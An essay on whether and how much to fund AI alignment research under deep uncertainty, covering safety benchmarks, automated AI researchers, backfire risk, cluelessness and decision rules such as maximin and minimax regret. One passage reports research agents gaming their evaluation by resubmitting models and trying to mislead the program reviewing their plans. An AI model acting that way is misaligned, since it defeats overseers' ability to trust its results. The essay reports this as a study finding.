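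Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for agents on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell if records of an agent's behaviour are safe or unsafe. Its correlation with a general knowledge test depends on how it is scored. The correlation is 0.71 if the score averages accuracy on the safe and the unsafe records, but 0.16 if it counts only the safe ones. Under R-Judge's official scoring, a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690 and outrank five of the 21 models with valid results, although those models can tell the two kinds of record apart to some extent.

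Small samples also make results unreliable. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two kinds of safety across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compared capability and safety across ten models and could not determine the direction of the association.

A model can also behave well in a test and still be dangerous. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 might count as less safe than GPT-2 only because it can help design weapons and GPT-2 cannot. A finance ministry cannot use any of these benchmarks to work out whether a budget removes 20 percent of the risk of catastrophe or 5 percent.

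### AI systems as alignment researchers

The cost of alignment research may soon fall sharply. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known problems to fix in small models, including deception, sycophancy and leaking private information. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them and shared their results. A separate program scored each trained model and rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general ability.

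On all ten problems, the agents' top-ranked methods improved behaviour on a further benchmark the agents had never seen. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the problems, Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

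An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, plus the cost of the chips used to train the models. One researcher's eight hours cost up to $1,200. The comparison is biased in the agents' favor, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

In a more ambitious trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an alignment test covering the ten problems. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent.

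This is good evidence that money can buy progress on problems that researchers know how to measure, and that a shortage of people may matter less than it used to. It is much weaker evidence that money would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to check, and that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because some failures appear only during tasks that last for days. Their agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, they resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, but in some they tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans.

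Starting the agents off with a human idea made no difference in that study. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), by contrast, found that people still played a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. The two findings are compatible because the first study asked agents to raise scores on a fixed set of benchmarks, while the second asked them to create benchmarks. Agents seem to be better at raising scores than at deciding what to measure. *Aligning Autoresearch* also found that agents were poor at locating where cheating on a test had occurred in a piece of work, a skill that automated safety research will need.

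Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in automated research to be harder to catch than errors in human research. Training rewards AI systems for work that reviewers approve of, so the errors that survive tend to be the ones that reviewers miss. Automation could therefore make the 20 percent case more likely by lowering the price of research, and the backfire case more likely by making errors harder to catch.

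### How likely backfire has to be

Suppose a government thinks the large budget will either remove 20 percent of the risk or add 5 percent to it. If the chance of backfire is q, the average effect is

20 × (1 − q) − 5 × q = 20 − 25q percent

This reaches zero when q is 80 percent. The small budget has a quarter of the effect in both cases, so its average reaches zero at the same point.

| Chance of backfire | Average effect of the large budget | Small budget beats nothing above a risk of | Large budget beats small above a risk of |
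|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.17% | 0.5% |
| 40% | 10% | 0.33% | 1% |
| 60% | 5% | 0.67% | 2% |
| 75% | 1.25% | 2.7% | 8% |
| 80% or more | Zero or negative | Never | Never |

A 60 percent chance of backfire gives the same thresholds as a guaranteed effectiveness of 5 percent, so the large budget meets its threshold under the AI experts' 3 percent forecast but not under the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. If backfire is certain, a higher risk of catastrophe makes both budgets worse.

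The government can also take the risk as given and work out what chance of backfire it can accept. At a 3 percent risk, the large budget is best if the chance of backfire is below about 67 percent. Between 67 and 76 percent, the small budget is best, and above 76 percent the government should spend nothing extra. At a 0.38 percent risk, the small budget is worthwhile only if the chance of backfire is below 45 percent, and the large budget is never best.

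These limits look generous because the example assumes that success does four times as much good as a backfire does harm. If a backfire added 20 percent to the risk, the average effect would reach zero at a 50 percent chance of backfire.

### Effects that nobody can foresee

All these calculations need a probability of backfire, but some consequences may never have occurred to anyone. Philosophers call this problem "cluelessness". *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) retells a story about a boy who rescued another boy, supposedly Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube. Any good deed could have consequences like that, so it is unclear how anyone can act for the best.

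Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* that simple cases like this are not a real problem. A rescuer has no more reason to expect the person saved to become a tyrant than a benefactor, so the unknown effects can be treated as balanced. The harder cases are "complex", with real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them, as with Keynes's high barometer and black clouds. Greaves's example is malaria nets, which save lives and so may raise or lower the future population, and a larger population may be good or bad. Alignment research is complex in the same way, since there are reasons to think it makes advanced AI safer and reasons to think it brings advanced AI sooner.

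Mogensen suggests representing such ignorance by a set of probabilities. Under what he calls the maximality rule, you prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value under *every* probability in the set. Suppose the risk is 3 percent, and the evidence is consistent with any chance of backfire from 30 to 90 percent. Compared with spending nothing extra, the large budget gains 0.35 years of GDP if the chance of backfire is 30 percent and loses 0.19 if it is 90 percent. Under the rule, you prefer neither option to the other, and all three budgets are permissible.

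Anthony DiGiovanni takes the argument further. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, extends expected value to cover possibilities that nobody has thought of, and argues that we should then suspend judgment between any two strategies. A later summary, DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, which shares its title with Greaves's paper, sets out three premises:

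1. To prefer an action for the sake of everyone, everywhere and at all times, you need grounds to expect that it has better total consequences.
2. If your understanding of the consequences is too coarse, you have no such grounds.
3. Everyone's understanding of the total consequences of any action is in fact that coarse.

If all three premises are true, concern for the good of everyone gives us no more reason to fund alignment research than to leave it unfunded. The third premise rests partly on the fact that people trying to do the most good have repeatedly discovered considerations that showed a seemingly good plan to be bad, so they have probably missed others.

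DiGiovanni rejects the reply that unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad and therefore cancel out, because such a balance would be a coincidence. Discovering one new consideration changes what we should expect of those still undiscovered, and those changes need not offset each other. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (2023) instead treats the problem as one of fragile probabilities, which new evidence could easily change. On that view, someone whose best guess is a 60 percent chance of backfire can still act on it, even though a month of study might move it to 30 or 90 percent. DiGiovanni objects that picking one number from many equally defensible ones is arbitrary, even if having one may be useful.

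Another reply, from *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, is that no sharp line separates plausible probabilities from implausible ones, so the verdict can depend on whether an extreme probability falls just inside the set. In the running example with a 3 percent risk, if the set stops at a 65 percent chance of backfire, every probability in it favours the large budget. If the set extends to 70 percent, that is no longer true, yet few people could say why 65 percent is plausible and 70 percent is not.

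Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, propose setting aside the effects we are clueless about and basing decisions on the rest. They conclude that this favours helping people in the near term. The main objection is that bracketing can rank options in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A.

How much of this matters depends on whose welfare the funder counts. DiGiovanni says the argument affects only impartial concern for everyone and other very far-reaching aims, not values such as compassion and honesty. A government that counts only people now alive can accept or reject the large budget on much narrower grounds. At a 3 percent risk, it only has to decide whether the chance of backfire is below two-thirds. A philanthropist who counts a million future generations faces a harder question. The cost of the budget hardly matters at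 those stakes, so the choice depends on whether the chance of backfire is above or below 80 percent, and on whether the futures that the research makes more likely are better.

### What a funder can check

A funder does not need an exact probability of backfire if it can rule out high probabilities. For spillover, it can require researchers to report capability scores before and after applying a new method. The evaluation that Chen and colleagues used rejected methods that made a model less capable, but a funder also needs to know which methods make it more capable. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability, which would help a funder avoid paying for progress that would have happened anyway.

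A funder can guard against false reassurance by paying to test the reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team hide errors in a body of research and another try to find them. If the reviewers catch all 30 planted errors, for example, the funder can be 95 percent confident that they miss fewer than about one in ten errors of that kind. But AI systems may make kinds of errors that nobody would think to plant, so a good result lowers the chance of backfire but doesn't eliminate it.

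Labs decide whether to adopt a method and whether to deploy systems early. Before paying for a method, a funder can ask a lab to state in writing whether it would use the method and what evidence would make it release a system sooner. If the lab refuses to answer, the funder can support work that is useful without the lab's cooperation, such as independent testing. A refusal is also evidence that non-adoption and early release are both more likely than the funder may have assumed.

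A government might conclude from such checks, taken together, that the chance of backfire is well below two-thirds, which is enough to justify the large budget at a 3 percent risk. The checks cannot answer DiGiovanni's objection, because they cannot test for consequences that no one has thought of.

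## Choosing without a single probability: worst case, regret and ambiguity

Even after all of these checks, a government may not know whether the ten-year risk is 0.01 or 12 percent, or how likely its research is to backfire. Several decision rules don't require a single probability for each outcome. Some need only a list of possible futures and the loss in each, while others use a set of probabilities. The rules give different results for the three budgets in the running example.

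### Ellsberg's urns

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described a choice that shows people treat known and unknown probabilities differently. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple version. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another contains 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportions. You win $100 if you draw a ball of a specified colour. Many people prefer to draw from the first urn, whichever colour wins.

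No single probability can explain this. Someone who prefers the first urn when red wins must think the chance of drawing red from the second is below 50 percent. If they also prefer the first urn when black wins, they must think the chance of drawing black from the second is below 50 percent too. The two chances would then add up to less than 100 percent, which is impossible. Economists call this preference for known probabilities ambiguity aversion.

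Some philosophers think people should assign precise probabilities anyway. John Broome, writing about climate policy, advises governments to make their best guess and maximise expected value. James Joyce disagrees and argues that if the evidence is incomplete, our opinions should often be "similarly incomplete, imprecise or equivocal". Assigning 50 percent to each urn would hide the fact that you know much more about the first. Mogensen and Thorstad, who discuss both views, identify a practical worry behind Joyce's: the best policy under a government's best guess may be catastrophic under another probability that the evidence allows.

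### Four rules that need no probabilities

The table gives each option's loss in the twelve futures, in years of GDP, with its regret in brackets. An option's regret is its loss minus the smallest loss any option has in that future.

| Risk | Research | Nothing extra | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Works well | 0.012 (0) | 0.021 (0.009) | 0.110 (0.098) |
| 0.01% | Works a little | 0.012 (0) | 0.022 (0.010) | 0.111 (0.099) |
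| 0.01% | Backfires | 0.012 (0) | 0.022 (0.010) | 0.113 (0.101) |
| 0.38% | Works well | 0.456 (0.013) | 0.443 (0) | 0.465 (0.022) |
| 0.38% | Works a little | 0.456 (0) | 0.460 (0.004) | 0.533 (0.077) |
| 0.38% | Backfires | 0.456 (0) | 0.472 (0.016) | 0.579 (0.123) |
| 3% | Works well | 3.60 (0.62) | 3.43 (0.45) | 2.98 (0) |
| 3% | Works a little | 3.60 (0.08) | 3.57 (0.05) | 3.52 (0) |
| 3% | Backfires | 3.60 (0) | 3.66 (0.06) | 3.88 (0.28) |
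| 12% | Works well | 14.40 (2.78) | 13.69 (2.07) | 11.62 (0) |
| 12% | Works a little | 14.40 (0.62) | 14.23 (0.45) | 13.78 (0) |
| 12% | Backfires | 14.40 (0) | 14.59 (0.19) | 15.22 (0.82) |

*Maximin* picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The largest losses are 14.40 with nothing extra, 14.59 with the small budget and 15.22 with the large one, so the government spends nothing extra.

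These are expected losses, however. The worst actual outcome is the catastrophe itself, which costs 120 years of GDP regardless of what the government has spent on research. With that spending added, the worst cases are 120, 120.01 and 120.10, so maximin applied to actual outcomes would reject any research that only made catastrophe less likely, however well it worked. Comparing expected losses avoids this result.

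*Minimax regret*, which the statistician Leonard Savage discussed in 1951, is the rule of choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. The largest regrets are 2.78 with nothing extra, 2.07 with the small budget and 0.82 with the large one, so the government chooses the large budget. At a 12 percent risk, it would lose more by missing research that works than by paying for research that backfires.

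Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, explain why planners often prefer minimax regret to maximin. If every option does badly in one disastrous future, a tiny difference between the options in that future can settle the choice under maximin, even if one option is much better in every other future. They also compared the two rules on random problems with three options, two equally likely futures and costs between 0 and 1. The average cost was slightly lower under minimax regret (0.329) than under maximin (0.343).

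*Hurwicz's rule* scores each option by its best and worst cases:

score = w × largest loss + (1 − w) × smallest loss

The weight w runs from 0 for a complete optimist to 1 for a complete pessimist, and the option with the lowest score wins. Spending nothing extra wins at every weight, because its smallest loss (0.012) and its largest loss are both lower than those of the other options. The rule leaves out how much both research budgets save when the risk is 12 percent and the research works well, because that future is neither the best nor the worst case for either budget.

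The last of the four rules gives every future *equal weight*, following the principle of insufficient reason. The average losses are 4.62, 4.55 and 4.41, so the large budget is best. Sunstein calls the principle essentially arbitrary, because having no reason to think one future more likely than another is not a reason to think they are equally likely. The answer also depends on how finely someone divides the possibilities. If the sceptic listed seven more levels of risk close to 0.01 percent, the average risk would fall from 3.8 to 1.4 percent and the small budget would be best.

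### The list of futures

All four rules avoid probabilities, but somebody still has to decide which futures belong on the list. That choice can matter more than the choice of rule:

| Rule | All twelve futures | Without the backfire cases | Highest risk is 0.38% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Nothing extra | Large | Nothing extra |
| Minimax regret | Large | Large | Nothing extra |
| Hurwicz | Nothing extra | Depends on the weight | Nothing extra |
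| Equal weights | Large | Large | Nothing extra |

Without the backfire cases, the biggest possible loss is 13.78 with the large budget and 14.40 with no extra spending, so maximin and minimax regret both favor the large budget. Under Hurwicz's rule, the government spends nothing extra if it puts a weight below about 5 percent on the worst case, chooses the small budget between 5 and 16 percent, and chooses the large one above 16 percent, so even a fairly optimistic government would choose the large budget.

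If the highest risk on the list is 0.38 percent, every rule in the table selects no extra spending. The largest regrets are then 0.013 for nothing extra, 0.016 for the small budget and 0.123 for the large one. The minimax regret choice also depends on how bad a backfire could be. If the large budget could add more than about 14 percent to the risk, rather than 5 percent, the rule would select the small budget.

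Anderson and Zachary show that when a planner sets n quantities, each of which can vary continuously, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the result. For a single budget, that means at most two. In the running example, all three of the largest regrets come from the two futures in which the risk is 12 percent and the research either works well or backfires. The government could delete the other ten futures without changing its choice. Anderson and Zachary conclude that planners often replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

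This is awkward for anyone who uses these rules because they distrust forecasts. They may object to giving 12 percent any particular probability, but if they leave it on the list it may still decide the budget, and if they remove it as too far-fetched they have made a judgement of probability.

### Options that nobody chooses

Minimax regret has a further weakness. Adding an option can change the government's choice even if it doesn't choose the new option.

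Suppose an official proposes a programme to inspect AI systems before labs release them. It costs as much as the large budget. In the futures where research would backfire, because labs rush to release whatever looks safe, inspection removes 12 percent of the risk. In the other futures it achieves nothing. The largest regrets become:

| Option | Largest regret before | Largest regret after |
|---|---|---|
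| Nothing extra | 2.78 | 2.78 |
| Small budget | 2.07 | 2.07 |
| Large budget | 0.82 | 2.45 |
| Inspection | – | 2.88 |

Inspection has the largest regret, so the government rejects it. But the government now chooses the small research budget instead of the large one, although it has learned nothing new about either. The large budget looks worse because, if research backfires, the government could have been much better off with inspection.

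Decision theorists say that the regret rule violates the "independence of irrelevant alternatives", meaning that adding a third option can change how it ranks the other two. Some defend this, since regret compares what you did with what you could have done. In public budgeting, however, it invites manipulation. Anderson and Zachary warn that when a planner is choosing among projects from several firms, a firm may be able to game the process. An opponent of alignment research could do the same by proposing a programme that nobody expects to fund. When options are compared two at a time, the rule can also rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

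Anderson and Zachary summarise a long series of results showing that any decision rule that does not imply probabilities for the scenarios will in some cases break a principle that many people consider part of rational choice. Other theorists have found sets of principles that lead to minimax regret, so the dispute is about which principles to give up.

### Using a set of probabilities

A government often knows more than which futures are possible. In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule called *maxmin expected utility* for decision-makers who have a set of probability assignments. The decision-maker calculates each option's expected value under every assignment in the set, then chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. The rule is the same as ordinary expected value when the set contains only one assignment, and it gives the same answer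 as maximin when the set contains every possible assignment.

Modest judgements can change which budget is best. Suppose the government assumes only that, at each level of risk, the research is no more likely to backfire than to work well. The highest expected losses are then 14.40 with nothing extra, 14.23 with the small budget and 13.78 with the large one, so the large budget is best. Without that assumption, the government would have spent nothing extra.

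Another way to form a set is to spread most of the probability equally over the twelve futures and leave the rest unassigned, which could fall on any of them. To find an option's lowest expected value, we put the unassigned part on that option's worst future. The large budget is best if the unassigned part is below about 18 percent, the small budget is best between 18 and 26 percent, and spending nothing extra is best above 26 percent. The margins are narrow, though, and with 20 percent unassigned the three expected losses differ by less than 0.02 years of GDP.

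Mogensen and Thorstad object that maxmin expected utility gives extreme probabilities too much influence. They compare the set of probability assignments to a committee in which each member supports one assignment. The rule evaluates each option by the assignment of the member most pessimistic about it, even if nearly all the others disagree. If two policies do equally badly under extreme assumptions, the rule ranks them equally, even if one is much better under moderate assumptions. Hurwicz's rule has the same problem when applied to a set of probabilities, because it uses only the most optimistic and most pessimistic assignments. This is one motive for robust satisficing, which favours options that do well enough across a wide range of assignments.

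Two simpler rules do not rank the options by their extremes, but they may not help a finance ministry choose a budget. The first permits any option that is best under at least one probability assignment in the set, so if the set contains every assignment, it permits all three budgets. The second permits only an option that is best under *every* assignment in the set, which rules out all three.

In the 1980s, the economist Truman Bewley proposed staying with the status quo unless some alternative is better under every probability in the set. With equal weights, the small budget passes *Bewley's rule* against spending nothing if the unassigned part is below about 26 percent, and the large budget passes if it is below 20 percent.

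The rule's recommendation depends on what the government already spends. Suppose half the probability is unassigned. A government that now spends nothing extra should keep doing so, because under some admissible assignments either budget would make things worse. But a government that already has the large budget should keep it, because under other assignments cutting it would make things worse. Two governments with the same evidence and values would therefore keep spending amounts that differ by 1 percent of GDP a year. Stability may be worth something, because researchers can't plan around a budget that changes with every new survey, but the rule would also preserve whatever amount a legislature happened to choose first.

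### When the worst case should decide

Sunstein defends Knightian uncertainty against economists such as Milton Friedman, who held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Sunstein agrees that people's choices suggest probabilities, but says the same is true of his two Labradors' decisions about strangers and cars. He imagines an urn of 250 balls in unknown proportions, where drawing a blue ball wins $1,000 and drawing a green one loses $1,000. A person's willingness to draw reveals something about that person but doesn't show how many balls are of each colour.

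Accepting Knightian uncertainty does not commit anyone to maximin. The philosopher John Rawls thought the rule suited only special situations with three features:

1. People cannot assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
2. They care little for what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options they reject have outcomes that they could hardly accept.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner used these conditions to defend a limited version of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against serious dangers before they have proof. In Gardiner's example, option A leads to either winning $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either winning $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the chances, B seems clearly right, since an extra $50 is not worth the possibility of being shot. Gardiner adds that the threat must be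 realistic, so that governments need not guard against every imaginable disaster. He thought climate change and genetically modified crops met the conditions. Sunstein remarks that the crops example now looks badly out of date.

It is difficult for any AI policy to meet all of these conditions. Banning advanced AI might remove the worst case, but it fails Rawls's second condition because it would give up what Sunstein calls "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. Alignment research gives up much less, because society can still enjoy the benefits of AI, but it doesn't remove the worst case. All three options in the running example leave a possible 12 percent risk, so none of them resembles the slap on the wrist.

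Sunstein suggests asking how much worse one option's worst case is than another's, and what the government would lose by following maximin. In the running example, the worst-case loss under the large budget is 0.82 years of GDP, or about 6 percent, greater than under spending nothing. If the government follows maximin and spends nothing, it might miss a saving of 2.78 years of GDP. These figures don't settle the choice, but they make maximin look unattractive here. If the research could not backfire, maximin would favour the large budget, and the case for following the rule would be much stronger.

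### Harsanyi's objection and the limits of precaution

The main objection to Rawls's use of maximin, raised by the economist John Harsanyi and others, was that people would choose by maximin only if they were infinitely averse to risk. Sunstein illustrates this with a choice between two options. The first offers a 99.9999 percent chance of great wealth and a 0.0001 percent chance of something terrible. The second offers a 60 percent chance of a very bad outcome and a 40 percent chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin requires choosing the second, because its worst outcome is slightly less bad, but hardly anyone would want it.

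Anderson and Zachary show mathematically that the worst scenario gains weight as a decision-maker who maximises expected utility becomes more averse to risk. In the limit, it alone determines the decision, however small its probability.

Sunstein replies that Harsanyi's objection assumes probabilities that Knightian uncertainty rules out. If nobody can say that the chance of disaster is 0.0001 percent, preferring safety need not show infinite aversion to risk. He concedes that the objection has force when people know a range for the probability. If the chance of a terrible outcome is known to be between 0.02 and 0.05 percent, following maximin may still mean paying far too much to avoid it. The dispute over AI lies between these cases. The four levels of risk in the running example have an upper limit, but that limit is 12 percent, which is too high for Harsanyi's objection to be decisive.

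Critics also charge that a strict precautionary principle forbids every option. If it rules out any policy with a credible chance of making a catastrophe more likely, it rules out alignment research that might speed up dangerous systems. It also rules out spending nothing, since that might forgo the research that would have prevented the catastrophe. Maximin avoids this problem because it compares options by their worst cases, and at least one option always has the least bad worst case. But it can still be ruinously expensive. Sunstein imagines a society facing up to 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, each of which it could eliminate at a high price. Paying to eliminate even one might leave no money for dangers that are less extreme but have a 90 percent chance of occurring. A government that applies maximin to AI needs a reason not to apply it to engineered pandemics and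 every other credible threat.

Sunstein still thinks it reasonable to take strong protective measures against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability when waiting to learn more would be imprudent. If we take too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it". That attitude may be fair when the extra precautions only waste some money, but it is less reassuring when they could backfire.

### Evidence from climate economics

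Nobody has measured how these rules would change real spending on alignment research, but researchers in climate economics have run them through detailed models. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, combined published assumptions about economic growth, the climate, the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming into 100 models. They found the best policy for each model, then tested each policy in all 100 models.

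The policy with the smallest maximum regret eliminates net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. The policy that maximises expected welfare, with the models weighted equally, does so nearly thirty years later. Under the minimax-regret policy, peak warming averages 2.2°C above pre-industrial levels and never exceeds 2.6°C in any of the models. Across all combinations of policy and model, peak warming averages 2.6°C and reaches 5°C.

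The reason is that emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than the ideal amount causes, on average, about four times as much regret as emitting 500 billion tonnes less. The largest regret from emitting too much is about fifteen times the largest from emitting too little. Models in which warming permanently slows economic growth account for most of the worst cases. But the result does not depend only on those cases, because a policy chosen to minimise average regret also eliminates emissions by 2050.

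The running example has a similar but weaker asymmetry. Failing to fund research that works can cost 2.78 years of GDP, while funding research that backfires can cost 0.82. Funding the wrong alignment research may also increase the danger, whereas cutting emissions too quickly wastes money but does not warm the planet. The climate results therefore support generous spending on alignment only if the possible harm from a backfire is much smaller than the possible benefit.

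Minimax regret can also handle disagreement about values. Economists dispute the discount rate, which determines how much less a future benefit counts than a present one. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022) applies the rule to ranges of both discount rates and climate models. The resulting policy has a fairly low discount rate of 2 percent a year and keeps warming below 2°C under most of the weightings of costs and damages. A government could treat the dispute over future generations the same way, by listing futures in which they count and futures in which they don't. Nearly all the largest regrets would then come from the futures in which they count, because the stakes there are much higher.

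Risk aversion has less predictable effects. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, reviews studies of the social cost of carbon, the damage from emitting one more tonne. When long-run economic growth is uncertain, greater risk aversion can either raise or lower this cost, depending on how willing people are to shift consumption between years. When the uncertainty is about an irreversible change, such as the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, greater risk aversion always raises the cost in the examples Cai describes. Cutting emissions then works as insurance, because it makes the disaster less likely.

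### Whether caution favours safety spending

Alignment research looks like insurance too. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory allows people to be averse to risk in a way that expected value does not. You start with the value of the worst outcome, then add each possible improvement on it, multiplied by R(p) rather than by its probability p. For a risk-averse person, R(p) is smaller than p, so the possibility that things go well counts for less.

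*Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022) describes a birdwatcher who can visit a reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second reserve has the higher expected value, at 50 species, but a slightly risk-averse person would choose the first. Pettigrew mostly uses a moderate degree of risk aversion, R(p) = p^1.5, under which the birdwatcher would accept as few as 35 species for certain instead of the gamble.

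At a 3 percent risk, research that removes a fifth of the danger is worth 0.72 years of GDP by expected value and about 1.07 years with this degree of risk aversion. In the optimistic case of the running example, the same risk aversion lowers the risk at which the large budget beats the small one from 0.5 to about 0.33 percent. Buchak likewise concludes that risk-averse donors should choose a programme that makes a terrible event less likely over one that brings a small, certain benefit of the same expected value.

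Pettigrew reaches almost the opposite conclusion with the same theory. His model includes a future worse than extinction, in which ten billion people at a time live in misery for a billion years. He gives it a probability of one in 10 million, and makes an equally long, extremely happy future 100 times more likely, at one in 100,000. Preventing extinction makes both futures slightly more likely. Expected value strongly favors preventing it, because the happy future gains much more probability than the miserable one.

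But with moderate risk aversion, the happy future's weight falls from one in 100,000 to about one in 32 million, while the miserable future's weight rises from one in 10 million to about one in 6.7 million. The miserable future now has nearly five times the weight of the happy one. On these weights, a donor would do better to give nothing than to fund extinction prevention, and better still to fund a charity that worked towards a painless end to humanity. Pettigrew knows that many readers will treat this as a reason to reject one of the assumptions, and does not say which conclusion to draw.

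Buchak and Pettigrew get different results because their worst outcomes differ. Risk aversion strengthens the case for preventing catastrophe if catastrophe is the worst possible outcome, but it can weaken or reverse that case if something worse could happen to the survivors. A government that counts only people now alive can largely ignore the billion years of misery. For a philanthropist who counts distant generations, it matters whether alignment research would also make a miserable future less likely. Pettigrew finds that, at this degree of risk aversion, his conclusion soon fails if a programme improves the quality of the surviving futures as well as preventing extinction.

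Philosophers also disagree about whether people should be risk-averse on others' behalf. Pettigrew describes the leader of eight climbers, roped together, who must decide whether to attempt a dangerous section. Five would accept the danger and three would not, but the leader cannot consult them. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because a decision that could seriously harm people should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Snowden (2019) argues in *Should we give to more than one charity?* that people may be cautious about their own welfare but should maximise expected welfare when choosing for others.

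Under ambiguity aversion, greater uncertainty about the danger can also strengthen the case for research, while greater uncertainty about the research can weaken it. Under maxmin expected utility, if the government knows that the large budget removes 20 percent of the risk but doesn't know how high the risk is, it judges every option by the highest admissible risk. If that is 12 percent, the rule strongly favours the large budget. If the government instead knows that the risk is 3 percent, but knows only that the chance of backfire is between 30 and 90 percent, it judges both budgets by the 90 percent figure and spends nothing extra.

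### Donors who want to have made a difference

Some donors are concerned more narrowly with whether their own money achieves anything. Greaves and colleagues describe Evie, a donor with $1,000 who thinks that reducing extinction risk has the highest expected value, but that her gift would almost certainly change nothing. The evidence on malaria nets is much better, and they very probably do some good. Many people in her position choose something like the nets, and often explain this as risk aversion.

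Greaves and colleagues point out that this explanation works only if Evie is averse to risk in the difference *she* makes. If she were averse to risk in how well the world goes, reducing the chance of extinction might look even better. The same distinction applies to ambiguity. Nobody knows exactly how much an extinction-prevention programme achieves, but the total danger is already highly ambiguous, and there is no particular reason to think the programme adds to that ambiguity.

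In the running example without the backfire cases, a government that uses maximin to judge how well the *world* goes chooses the large budget, because 13.78 is the smallest worst-case loss. If it instead applies maximin to the difference it makes, it spends nothing extra, because that makes a difference of exactly zero in every future. If the risk turns out to be 0.01 percent, the large budget makes the world worse off by about 0.10 years of GDP, nearly all of it wasted money. Spending nothing extra avoids that loss but leaves the government exposed to a much larger one.

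When several donors are cautious in this way, the combined result can be certain to be worse than if they had all taken the risk. In one of the paper's examples, Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project that saves two lives but does some slight harm, or a risky one that saves either four lives or none. If both choose the risky project, exactly one of them will succeed, so they are certain to save four lives. If each wants to be sure of having made a difference, both choose the safe project, which also saves four lives in total but does the harm twice.

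Alignment funders may be in a similar position. Suppose two research approaches rest on opposite assumptions about how AI systems will develop, and one of those assumptions must be right. If two funders each back a different approach, they can be sure that one will succeed, but each still has a good chance of achieving nothing. A funder who cannot accept that risk may choose a safer project with visible but smaller results. Greaves and colleagues suggest that such donors may really want their own lives to be more meaningful. They do not call this wrong, but they distinguish it from benevolence, the desire that the world be better whoever improves it.

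## Testing a budget across many futures with robust decision making

Maximin, minimax regret and the other rules choose among the three budgets as they stand. Robust decision making (RDM), which researchers at RAND began to develop in the 1990s, starts from a similar table of futures but uses it to improve the budgets. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) describes the aim as "not to make better predictions, but to yield better decisions". Analysts look for the conditions under which each budget fails, and the government then designs a better one.

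The more usual approach is to predict first and act on the prediction. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, give an example of how this can go wrong. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country's preparations did not allow for people spreading a disease before or without developing symptoms. When Covid-19 spread that way, the plans were of little use, even though the forecast of a pandemic had been broadly right.

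### The steps

An RDM study usually goes through five steps:

1. The people involved list their goals, their options and the things they are unsure about, and agree on a model that connects them.
2. Analysts run every option through the model in many different futures.
3. They look for the conditions that an option's failures have in common, which is called scenario discovery.
4. They redesign the option so that it fails less often or less badly.
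5. They test the new version, search for futures in which it fails too, and repeat the process.

In the running example, the goal is a small loss, the options are the three budgets, the uncertainties are the risk and the effectiveness of the research, and the model is the loss formula. A real study would normally use a computer simulation with dozens of uncertain inputs and hundreds or thousands of futures. Nobody has to agree on a forecast before starting, because the sceptic and the worried researcher can each add their own futures to the list and argue afterwards about what the results mean.

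Someone has to decide what counts as failure. RDM studies often use regret, so an option passes in a given future if it does nearly as well as the best option for that future. Robust satisficing means choosing the option that is good enough in the widest range of futures. Mogensen and Thorstad note that RDM's developers give no rule for how small the regret has to be, and presumably leave this to the decision-maker.

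### Carbon taxes and subsidies

*Carrots and sticks for new technology* (Robalino and Lempert, 2000), an early RAND study, is still a standard illustration of the method. Robalino and Lempert asked whether governments should rely on a carbon tax alone or also subsidise low-emission technology. Standard economic theory favours the tax alone unless markets fail in certain ways, and people disagreed about how serious those failures were.

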